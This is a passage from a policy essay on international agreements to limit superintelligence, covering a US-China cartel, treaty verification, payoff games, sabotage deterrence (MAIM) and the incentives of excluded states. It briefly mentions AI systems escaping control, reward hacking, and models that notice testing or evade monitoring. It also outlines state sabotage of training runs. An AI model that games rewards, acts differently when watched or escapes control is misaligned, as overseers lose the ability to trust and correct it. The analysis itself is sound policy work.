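Excluded governments would have reason to work in secret, as Iraq and Libya did on nuclear weapons. A secret programme would probably be short of chips and rushed, and its developers could not ask foreign experts to check their work. Suppose it had a 30 per cent chance of losing control, while the cartel's two programmes had 10 per cent each. The chance that at least one of the three would lose control would be 43 per cent, slightly more than the 41 per cent for five programmes working openly at 10 per cent each.

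## Would the leading states accept limits on their own programmes?

The United States and China would give up far more under a universal ban than any great power gave up under the NPT, which let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. As the two leaders in AI, they would have to forgo a technology that each thinks might settle their rivalry.

The leading states have one reason to stop that the nuclear powers lacked, because a superintelligence might act against the country that built it. How much this matters to each government depends on how likely it thinks such a disaster is and whether it expects its rivals to stop too.

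### Have great powers done this before?

Emery-Xu and colleagues listed the world's arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Small states have often accepted such limits, but they could rely on a great power for protection. A great power would have to rely on a loose coalition of weaker states, and none has been willing to do so.

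The superpowers gave up little when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, although it bans developing the weapons as well as stockpiling them. Germ weapons can infect the side that uses them, and both superpowers already had the hydrogen bomb. British analysts thought germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beside it. The ban also suited the great powers because it denied poorer states a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. Members accepted a treaty without inspections because they did not expect cheating to put them in serious danger, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it flagrantly.

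Missile defence follows a similar pattern. In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited systems for shooting down each other's missiles. Those systems worked badly, and either side could overwhelm them by building more missiles, so neither gave up much. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the technology began to look viable. Emery-Xu and his co-authors make a similar point about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower saw much military use for them there, and the treaty restricts only deployment.

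This record is discouraging, but the claim is hard to disprove. Nearly every weapon has a substitute, so a sceptic can explain away any treaty that great powers sign. Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped battleships under the naval treaty of 1922, when battleships were the most prized weapons at sea, but a sceptic could reply that they still had cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers. The ABM Treaty also lasted thirty years. A pause that long would give researchers a lot of time to learn how to control a superintelligence.

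It is also unclear whether superintelligence has a substitute. If James Fearon is right that a well-protected nuclear arsenal would deter even a state with superintelligence, the United States and China could do without it and still be safe from conquest. Like germ weapons, superintelligence could then hurt its owner and would add little to what the great powers already have. Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident about nuclear deterrence. They suggest that advanced AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. A government that believed this would not see its nuclear arsenal as a substitute for superintelligence.

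### Why cheating pays more under a ban

Suppose two rivals agree to keep 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one secretly builds 1,800. The other can still destroy the cheat, so the extra 800 warheads are of little use. But if they had agreed to have none, 800 secret warheads would give the cheat a monopoly, and it could threaten its rival without fear of nuclear retaliation.

American and Russian negotiators have always set ceilings on nuclear arsenals well above zero, as they did in New START. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that an extra warhead was worth little to either side once each was sure that it could retaliate after an attack. They also say that major powers prefer agreements whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

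A ban on superintelligence sets the limit at zero. The better the ban works, the more a state stands to gain by secretly breaking it. It also has to work better than the NPT, because even one hidden superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose.

A state would have at least two reasons not to cheat by building a superintelligence in secret. It might lose control of the system, and it would earn little money from the programme because nobody could openly sell what it produced. The lack of income weakens the commercial motive for cheating, but not the military one.

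A better reply is that the other parties would keep their chips and existing models under MIRI's draft, so they could restart large training runs as soon as they discovered a violation. The cheat would have a head start instead of a monopoly, and the length of that head start would depend on the details of the treaty. Emery-Xu and his co-authors would judge any such agreement by how soon others would discover a violation, how soon the cheat could finish, whether anybody could disrupt the work in between, and where each major power would stand if the agreement collapsed. They think a simple ban on large amounts of computing does better by these criteria than rules that try to separate good uses from bad ones, because inspectors could recognise a violation sooner.

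### A two-player example

A simple game shows how much depends on the risk of losing control. Suppose that the United States and China each decide whether to build superintelligence, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented:

- If both hold back, each gets 50.
- If one builds and keeps control, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing.
- If both build and both keep control, they split the 100.
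- If anyone loses control, both get nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that any one programme loses control. If its rival holds back, a state gets 50 by holding back too and an average of 100(1 − *p*) by building, so building is better if *p* is below 50 per cent. If its rival builds, a state gets nothing by holding back and an average of 50(1 − *p*)² by building too, so building is better unless loss of control is certain.

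| What the two states do | Payoffs if *p* is 10% | Payoffs if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one builds | 90 for the builder, 0 for the other | 40 for the builder, 0 for the other |
| Both build | 40.5 each | 8 each |

When *p* is below 50 per cent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore build and get 40.5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Verdier found between neighbours deciding whether to get the bomb. A promise to hold back would be worthless unless it could be enforced.

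When the risk is above 50 per cent, neither state wants to be the only builder. Restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold back, because neither then has a reason to build. A race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build does better by building as well. At a risk of 60 per cent, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. At a risk of 55 per cent, that threshold rises to 67 per cent.

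The two governments also have to agree about the danger, or at least each has to believe that the other is worried. Suppose Beijing puts the risk of losing control at 60 per cent for each programme, and knows that Washington puts it at 10. Washington will build. Beijing then expects a payoff of zero if it holds back and 8 if it races, so it races too, even though it estimates an 84 per cent chance that at least one of the two programmes will lose control.

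Hendrycks and colleagues fear that real governments would take such gambles. Citing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", they think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Manhattan Project scientists were much more careful. When some of them worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

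The state left behind is so reckless because the example makes losing the race as bad as a catastrophe. If a lone builder that kept control had to give 30 of its 100 to the other state, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as the risk was above 40 per cent, so neither government would have to trust the other's restraint. But each would have to trust the winner to share, and nobody could force a state with the only superintelligence to keep that promise.

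Enforcement can help when the risk is lower. Suppose that a state caught cheating in time ends up with 30, after sanctions and the loss of its project, instead of the 50 it would get under the agreement. At a 10 per cent risk of losing control, cheating becomes worse than complying once the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. At a 30 per cent risk, the threshold falls to one-half. But detection alone does not deter cheating, because a state that could return to the agreement and still collect its 50 would lose nothing by trying.

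### Mutual sabotage

A treaty that copied the NPT's promise to negotiate disarmament would not create such a penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues think one already exists, because the leading states can threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

A rival might first spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it by blackmailing an employee into tampering with the model or its training data, or by hacking in and spoiling the training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI.

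Defending a project against all of this would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it. They therefore argue that the great powers are already in a state of MAIM, whether or not they have negotiated anything.

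"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rival governments maintain mutual deterrence by telling each other what kinds of project would provoke an attack and what kind of attack to expect. Each side would also let the other see some of what its data centres were doing. Both would build those data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack.

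In the two-player example, MAIM would make a lone builder more likely to be caught and punished, which could make restraint worthwhile at risks well below 50 per cent. But it is an unreliable substitute for a limit, for several reasons.

Nobody has defined what counts as a bid for dominance. A training run that might lead to superintelligence looks like a larger version of the previous one, so it is harder to recognise than a missile launch. A government may wait too long for proof, or attack an ordinary commercial project on suspicion. Better training methods make this problem worse by letting dangerous work move to smaller data centres.

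Secrecy is another problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge to deter anybody. But they also point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a saboteur could make an attack look like a software fault. If the developer then blames its own engineers, it learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack.

Open attacks would send a clearer message but could start a war between two nuclear powers. Because of that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to missiles and want both sides to agree in advance on what each step means.

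Finally, MAIM discourages one state from pulling ahead, but the two leaders could still advance side by side. As long as neither was about to dominate the other or thought the other was about to lose control of its AI, neither would have a reason to attack. They might then both reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". Their own proposal, MAIM, could supply some of that force. A published ceiling on training would give MAIM the clear trigger it lacks, so a treaty and MAIM may work better together than alone.

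### A joint monopoly

The United States and China could also stop competing by building advanced AI together, which Emery-Xu and his co-authors call an international monopoly. One international body would control the most powerful systems and the chips needed to make them, and all countries would share the benefits.

The idea goes back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the American study behind the Baruch Plan. Its unanimous conclusion was that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that left atomic energy to rival nations and relied on inspectors to police them. It proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the industry, including the uranium mines.

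Verifying an AI monopoly held by a joint body would be simpler than verifying a ban that left the chips in national hands. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody outside the body had enough computing power to build a rival system, rather than work out what each country was doing in its data centres. If the body got far enough ahead, rivals might also see no point in trying to catch up.

A joint programme would also be somewhat safer than a race between two, because only one programme could lose control. In the example above, at a 10 per cent risk, a single programme that split its gains equally would be worth 45 to each state, compared with 40.5 if both raced and 50 if both held back. A monopoly limits the number of developers but not what they develop, so its members would still have to agree on how far development should go.

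The obvious danger is that one state captures the body and shuts everyone else out. Poorer countries would also have good reason to doubt that the great powers would share. Emery-Xu and his co-authors discuss two safeguards. Engineers might be able to design chips that will not start a large training run until several governments have supplied a digital key, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's network than to their own. The body could also put its data centres somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them if it had to.

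Nobody has shown that the keys are technically feasible. They would have to be open enough for each government to check that they worked, without showing an attacker how to defeat them. The political obstacle may be greater. Neither government is asking for a joint programme. American policymakers have shown more interest in a national one, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who warn that China would treat it as a threat and that satellites would easily spot it.

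### Agreed ceilings

A ceiling on capability would restrict the leading states less than a ban or a merger would. Each could keep its own programme and improve it up to an agreed level, which would rise as safety methods improved. Because both would probably be close to the ceiling, a small violation might give the cheat no more advantage than a few hundred extra warheads would under New START. This holds only if capability rises smoothly. A small violation would be decisive if a model just above the ceiling could automate AI research and improve itself quickly.

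The most prominent proposal of this kind is Altman's plan for evolving limits, which he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing before they could pass the first threshold. Such monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Altman called the plan a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

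Its measure would be perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that Jakub Pachocki had proposed using eight days earlier. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reported that the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. New abilities appeared as it fell, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity, but nobody knew in advance which score would bring them. This is a problem for a safety limit, because a developer could stay just above the agreed score and still be surprised by what its model can do.

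Another weakness, which Pachocki himself acknowledges according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, is that nobody knows how low the score can go. As the score approaches its floor, small improvements will correspond to larger leaps in ability. He also expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Yet he proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

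Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He agreed that developers should not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he published Anthropic's figures in return. But he objected that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and he warned that limiting it could make models less safe.

Under a limit on pretraining, developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's larger recent models have shown less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with a score of 2.67 for Fable 5.2 compared with 3.19 for the much smaller Haiku 5.5. The limit might therefore hold back the better-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

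He would combine several checks instead of relying on a single number. Evaluators would measure finished models and test whether they can evade monitoring. Companies would track how much AI is speeding up their research, admit resident auditors, and wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

This describes the danger better, but it would be harder to turn into a treaty. The United States and China could write a numerical limit into an agreement and argue about how to measure it. If the limit depended on auditors' judgement, each country would want to choose the auditors, and neither would want the other's auditors inside its best laboratory. Kaplan's measures therefore suit companies that answer to one government better than they suit rival states.

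American AI companies have sometimes slowed down without a treaty. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that requires independent testing. These pauses are short, and each company could resume at any time. OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. Governments considering limits on their own programmes would have the same complaint about each other, with more at stake.

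A common ceiling would also demand more of the leading country, which would have to stop first and give its rival time to catch up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect that if the lead is large, it will be hard to offer the leader enough in return for giving it up. Governments can also fail to see that a lead is temporary. Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, although Robert Oppenheimer had explained why it soon would. The best time to agree is therefore before either country is far ahead, which favours agreeing now, while American and Chinese models are still only months apart.

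But a ceiling that keeps rivals level would leave several developers on the verge of the same breakthrough if the agreement collapsed, and each would be tempted to cut corners to get there first. The paper suggests that a clear leader might have less reason to hurry.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments began formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement limits one use of AI but leaves both countries free to train whatever models they like.

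They went back to the subject in September 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said that the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

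According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the summit on 24 and 25 September added only the channel for reporting incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The Chinese account said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which "must be kept under human control".

None of this limits either country's own development. Lonergan says the talks would not restrain innovation on either side or change the balance between them, and that they come with no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than arms control.

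Trump did not want to go further. Weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, so that the United States could stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that he wrote before the summit that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it ..." and that China felt the same. Xi sounded more cautious and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not offer to limit Chinese models either.

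Outside experts have been more specific, though they have concentrated on war. In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out one American and one Chinese view of how the two countries should use AI in national security. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wanted a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both governments would use the term for the same practices.

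Both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 and that helps inform official talks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither government has endorsed their proposals. If both did, they would have agreed on rules for what AI may do in a crisis, but on no limit to its capabilities.

Even an ambitious private plan does not address whether the leading states would accept limits on their own programmes. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, used an AI model to help draft a proposal for a permanent dialogue that would meet four times a year and cover nuclear command, biological threats and the safety of the most advanced models. Under the proposal, cooperation should not require either country to compromise its legitimate security, economic or technological interests. Bishop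 doubts that even this is politically possible.

The incident channel might still make later limits easier to negotiate. In the two-player example, each state's choice depended on how dangerous it thought superintelligence was and on what it expected its rival to do. Regular reports of AI systems escaping control could persuade both governments that the danger is real, and show each that the other is worried too. But neither has to report incidents, and a government whose best model has just escaped has a strong reason to keep the escape secret.

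## Why would the excluded states comply?

A universal ban would stop the United States and China from building superintelligence, which endangers everyone, so most other states would have good reason to comply. Under a cartel, those states would have to promise not to build it while the two leaders continued to do so. The cartel's members would have to offer them benefits or threaten them to get that promise.

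Few excluded states could build a superintelligence soon. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*. The excluded states' compliance still matters because some make the chips or the machines used to produce them, several own enough chips to train a powerful model, and any could host a company that wanted to escape the rules.

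### What would they give up?

India, France and the Gulf states all want advanced AI under their own control. India is building a national pool of more than 38,000 AI chips, but most come from American companies, and its best-known developer, Sarvam, trained its leading models on thousands of imported H100s, according to Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control*. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study of India and the United Arab Emirates, concludes that most countries cannot realistically be completely self-sufficient, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

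A cartel would make that independence much harder to keep. While the United States and China compete, a country refused by one can turn to the other, much as India played its nuclear suppliers off against one another in the 1950s. If the two agreed on terms, that country would have almost no one else to turn to. Under a universal ban, these countries would also give up hope of reaching the frontier, but the United States and China would stop pulling further ahead.

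Some American allies might lose more from a ban than from a cartel. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea sell the machines, processors and memory that AI depends on. A cartel's members would keep buying these products, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would restrict work on better AI chips and remove one of the main reasons to buy more.

Poorer countries have no frontier programmes to give up, so they would mainly lose access to better models. A cartel that stopped its members from publishing model weights would cut off the supply of free Chinese models. A universal ban would leave today's models in use but delay any benefits that better models might bring to medicine or farming, and that delay would do the most harm where doctors and agronomists are scarce.

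### "Nuclear apartheid"

India has made the best-known case against a two-tier treaty. It tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why nuclear deterrence should work for the West but not for India, and why the bomb was dangerous in Indian hands if it made the five nuclear-weapon states safer.

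Singh used "apartheid" to mean unequal security as much as unequal status. Five states had nuclear weapons, and he thought another state's weapons protected most of the rest, but Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. India fought a war with China in 1962, China tested a bomb in 1964, and India then sought international guarantees but did not get them. Singh also objected to the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995, which he thought made the five arsenals permanently legitimate.

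Singh was defending his own government's decision to test, and his essay gives China's help for Pakistan's nuclear programme at least as much prominence as fairness. India might have tested a bomb under a fairer treaty too. But the complaint about fairness predates his essay. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*, Indian officials had been calling the system a form of apartheid since the late 1960s, and such resentment has political force in former colonies whether or not one accepts the charge of racism.

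Singh said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all. A universal ban on superintelligence resembles the first option. A cartel offers neither, though it could silence a powerful critic by admitting it. Under the heading "Join the club", Singh wrote that India was now a nuclear-weapon state whether or not others recognised it. Admitting India to an AI cartel would remove one opponent, but it would also add a country to the race to build superintelligence and strengthen Pakistan's grievance.

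### The complaint returns

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule divided the world in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment described its three groups as a few close allies with almost no restrictions, a group under arms embargoes that included China and Russia, and a large middle group. India was in the middle group. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. For a time, that order put even the closest US allies in the same position as China.

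About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using one of the two models, Mythos 5, to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy and water systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* complained that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin.

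The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

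Narendra Modi, a guest at the G7 summit, wanted access to be "broad and inclusive". Business Standard's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi says access to AI must be broad* also quotes him as saying that "all democratic nations" should have advanced AI models to protect their infrastructure. That would still leave two tiers of countries, with India in the upper one. Macron likewise wants to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. Both men objected mainly to which countries Washington had excluded, so a cartel might win them over by changing who has access. Poorer countries could not then count on them to oppose the cartel.

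China objects to exclusive groups in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* reported that Premier Li Qiang later warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. In June 2026 a senior economic official, Zhao Haibing, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches", according to Quartz (2026).

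The following month, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called on countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far. He also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. They included Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

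China is the main target of American chip controls, so it has an obvious interest in defending a right to develop AI and urging developing countries to oppose exclusive groups. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese officials have also reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some of China's best models. Still, joining a cartel would be embarrassing for Beijing given its public position. A universal ban would also conflict with a right to develop AI, but it would restrict every country's right equally.

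### Chips for Peace

Article IV of the NPT offered civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an equivalent for AI, named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together deny chips and computing services to countries that stayed outside. The United States and its democratic allies would start the scheme, and most states that accepted the terms could join.

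The benefits might include subsidised use of advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write the terms from the start. He admits that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short of their promises, and that China may offer help with fewer conditions.

Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* credits Atoms for Peace with helping to lay the groundwork for nuclear governance. It gives equal weight to the IAEA's independence, which the agency's director showed in 2003 by contradicting American claims about Iraq's weapons. But the precedent is mixed, because nuclear assistance also gave India much of what it needed for its 1974 test.

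*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint project. If they did both, the agreement would control what other countries did with their chips while the United States and its allies kept training the most advanced models.

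The June order made all such offers harder to believe. Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models but reached no agreement at the summit. According to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, India's government says Washington has promised it continued access, but that promise comes from the same government that issued the order.

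A country can stockpile reactor fuel to protect itself against an embargo, but it cannot stockpile access to a model in somebody else's data centre. The leaders could make their offer more credible by letting an independent body decide when they may cut off a member's access.

### Can access be shared without spreading the capability?

O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. The forms of sharing that best protect the supplier tend to leave the recipient most dependent:

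| What the leaders share | What a state keeps if it leaves | How the leaders could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and other products of AI | What it has already received | By stopping deliveries |
| Use of a model over the internet | The model's past answers, which it can use for distillation | Within a day |
| A supervised data centre on its territory | The chips, if it can seize them in working order | By switching the chips off remotely, if engineers can make that secure |
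| Ordinary chips | The chips | Only by refusing replacements |
| Model weights | A permanent copy | They could not |

Supervised data centres are the hardest case. In 2025 CNAS, a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep helping the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, with safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking America in AI computing. But a host that seized the chips could use them for a forbidden training run. O'Keefe regards chips that block forbidden uses as a more speculative safeguard than ordinary security.

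CNAS also recommends giving countries useful AI applications, so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Applications are the safest thing to share, and a cheap new drug may be worth more to a poor country than a data centre. But sharing them would do little for a government that fears dependence.

Sharing would be easier under a universal ban than under a cartel. If nobody could train a model above the ceiling, the leaders would have no secret superior models to protect, and could offer everyone the best that the treaty allowed. A cartel's members would be least willing to share their superior models, which outsiders would want most.

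### Market access

Trade is another inducement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. International bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering work in similar ways.

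A country that failed to enforce these rules, for example by continuing to trade with an outsider, could lose its own certification and, with it, access to the market. Sanctions usually weaken because each government would like the others to bear the cost, but under this arrangement governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would help protect trade secrets, and poorer countries could ask the organization to do the monitoring for them.

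The founders' size would matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country gains 10 from ignoring the standards and would lose 40 if all its AI-related trade stopped. It should join once certified countries account for more than a quarter of that trade. A country that gains 30 from ignoring the standards would wait until they account for three-quarters. Each new member raises the certified countries' share and puts more pressure on the rest.

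Customs officers would struggle to apply the import rule, because AI may soon be involved in designing almost any product. The larger gap is that the scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. The scheme could discourage a company from moving to a country with lax rules, but losing exports would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

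### Protection and a vote

The United States persuaded several countries to do without nuclear weapons by guaranteeing their security, and Singh complained that India never got an equivalent guarantee. Military alliances could still protect members from one another's conventional forces, and access to strong models would help them resist cyberattacks. But an American guarantee would not protect a country from the United States, and no guarantee would protect it from a misaligned superintelligence. A protector that had built a superintelligence might also need its allies much less than when it gave the guarantee.

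The leading states could also give other countries a share in decisions, but they have shown little enthusiasm for this. At a summit in Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global AI governance, according to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*. WAICO gives developing countries seats but not necessarily influence, according to Hindustan Times. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, observed that India has tried to shape international norms without committing to a binding global regime.

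A seat would be worth more if it came with votes on specific decisions. Trager and colleagues want countries with and without frontier AI on their organization's board. In a superintelligence treaty, the countries without it could vote on whether to raise the training ceiling and whether a supplier had good grounds for cutting off supply. This would give them some control over the two decisions most likely to hurt them.

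### Staying out

A state that refused to join would still have some AI. People have downloaded Chinese open-weight models more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua's *Xi Calls for Equitable Global AI Governance, Unveils New Cooperation Body* (2026). Nobody can recall those copies. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* points out that open models can handle ordinary business tasks and that the basic design of the leading ones is public. A country therefore has less to lose by defying a cartel, but also by complying with a ban on anything stronger.

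Existing models would gradually fall behind, and a cartel that included China would probably stop the release of new ones. A country could then try to attract the people who make them. MIRI worries that companies would move forbidden research to countries outside its proposed treaty, and that even a few experienced researchers could greatly help a programme there. The companies would keep the profits if they succeeded, but everyone would suffer if they lost control of the AI.

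MIRI's draft treaty would forbid member countries' people and companies to assist banned AI work anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and members would ban imports of AI services from non-members. To make joining attractive, the treaty would offer access to supervised computing for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

The import ban would seriously threaten a commercial company, because most of its customers would probably be in treaty countries. It would matter less if a rich government funded the company. The most plausible host is therefore a state with money, electricity and a large stock of chips, which fits the Gulf states better than most poor states.

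### Leaving

North Korea shows how quickly a state can abandon a treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal 19 days after it cut the inspectors' seals, though it did not test a bomb until more than three years later. In MIRI's account, most of the world responded with crippling sanctions, but these did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

An AI programme could move much faster if the departing state kept its chips. On the figures MIRI used for its training ceiling:

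| H100s the state keeps | Time to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days |
| 38,000 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | More than 3 years |
| 16 | About 200 years |

With 100,000 chips, a state could finish the run in less time than North Korea took between cutting the seals and giving notice. The second row matches the number of chips in India's national pool, but is a generous estimate for India because it assumes that the chips are all as good as H100s and can work as one cluster.

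A run of that size might be enough for a state with good data and researchers who knew current methods to rebuild a leading model, since most of this year's Claude models took less compute. It would not necessarily produce superintelligence, but sanctions that take years to have an effect would still come too late.

A state that withdrew without chips would be much worse off than North Korea was with its reactor and plutonium. To make its own chips, it would have to replace suppliers that China has spent years trying to match. MIRI's draft therefore requires a departing state to disable its clusters before it leaves. A state that expelled inspectors would presumably ignore this requirement too, leaving the other parties to rely on sabotage or force.

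MIRI expects a state outside the treaty to lose computing power as its chips wear out. But better training methods could easily outweigh this loss. If each year a fifth of the state's chips failed and training became three times as efficient, the state could do 2.4 times as much useful training as the year before.

### Could the middle powers act first?

In September, twenty countries and the European Union called for an institution to control frontier models, without waiting for the United States or China. A month later Kumar (2026), in *Ahimsa against extinction*, argued that India could not be a bystander while two countries decided how far superintelligence should go. Neither the call nor the paper proposed a treaty that middle powers would sign alone, but Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start a certification scheme and expand it. That alternative might also make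 a wider agreement easier to reach.

In theory, such a group could have great leverage, because it could include Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. South Korean companies are among the three that dominate the market for the fast memory used in the best AI chips. If all three governments stopped exports together, hardly anyone could build more of these chips.

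The United States and China would still have the chips they already own, and better methods would keep making those chips more useful. Taiwan depends on American help to defend itself, so it is hard to imagine its government withholding chips from the United States. South Korea has a similar problem.

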